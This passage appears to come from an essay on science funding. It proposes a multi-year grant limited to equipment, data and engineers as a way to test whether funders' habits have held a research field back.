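A funder could test which view is closer to the truth by offering the field a few million dollars a year that can be spent only on equipment, images, data and the engineers to run them. The offer would have to last several years, because groups that have never employed an engineer would need time to hire one and think of projects. Many strong proposals would suggest that funders' habits had held the field back. If nearly all of them came from the climate modellers and satellite analysts who already use such tools, the rest of the field probably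 needs little besides people.
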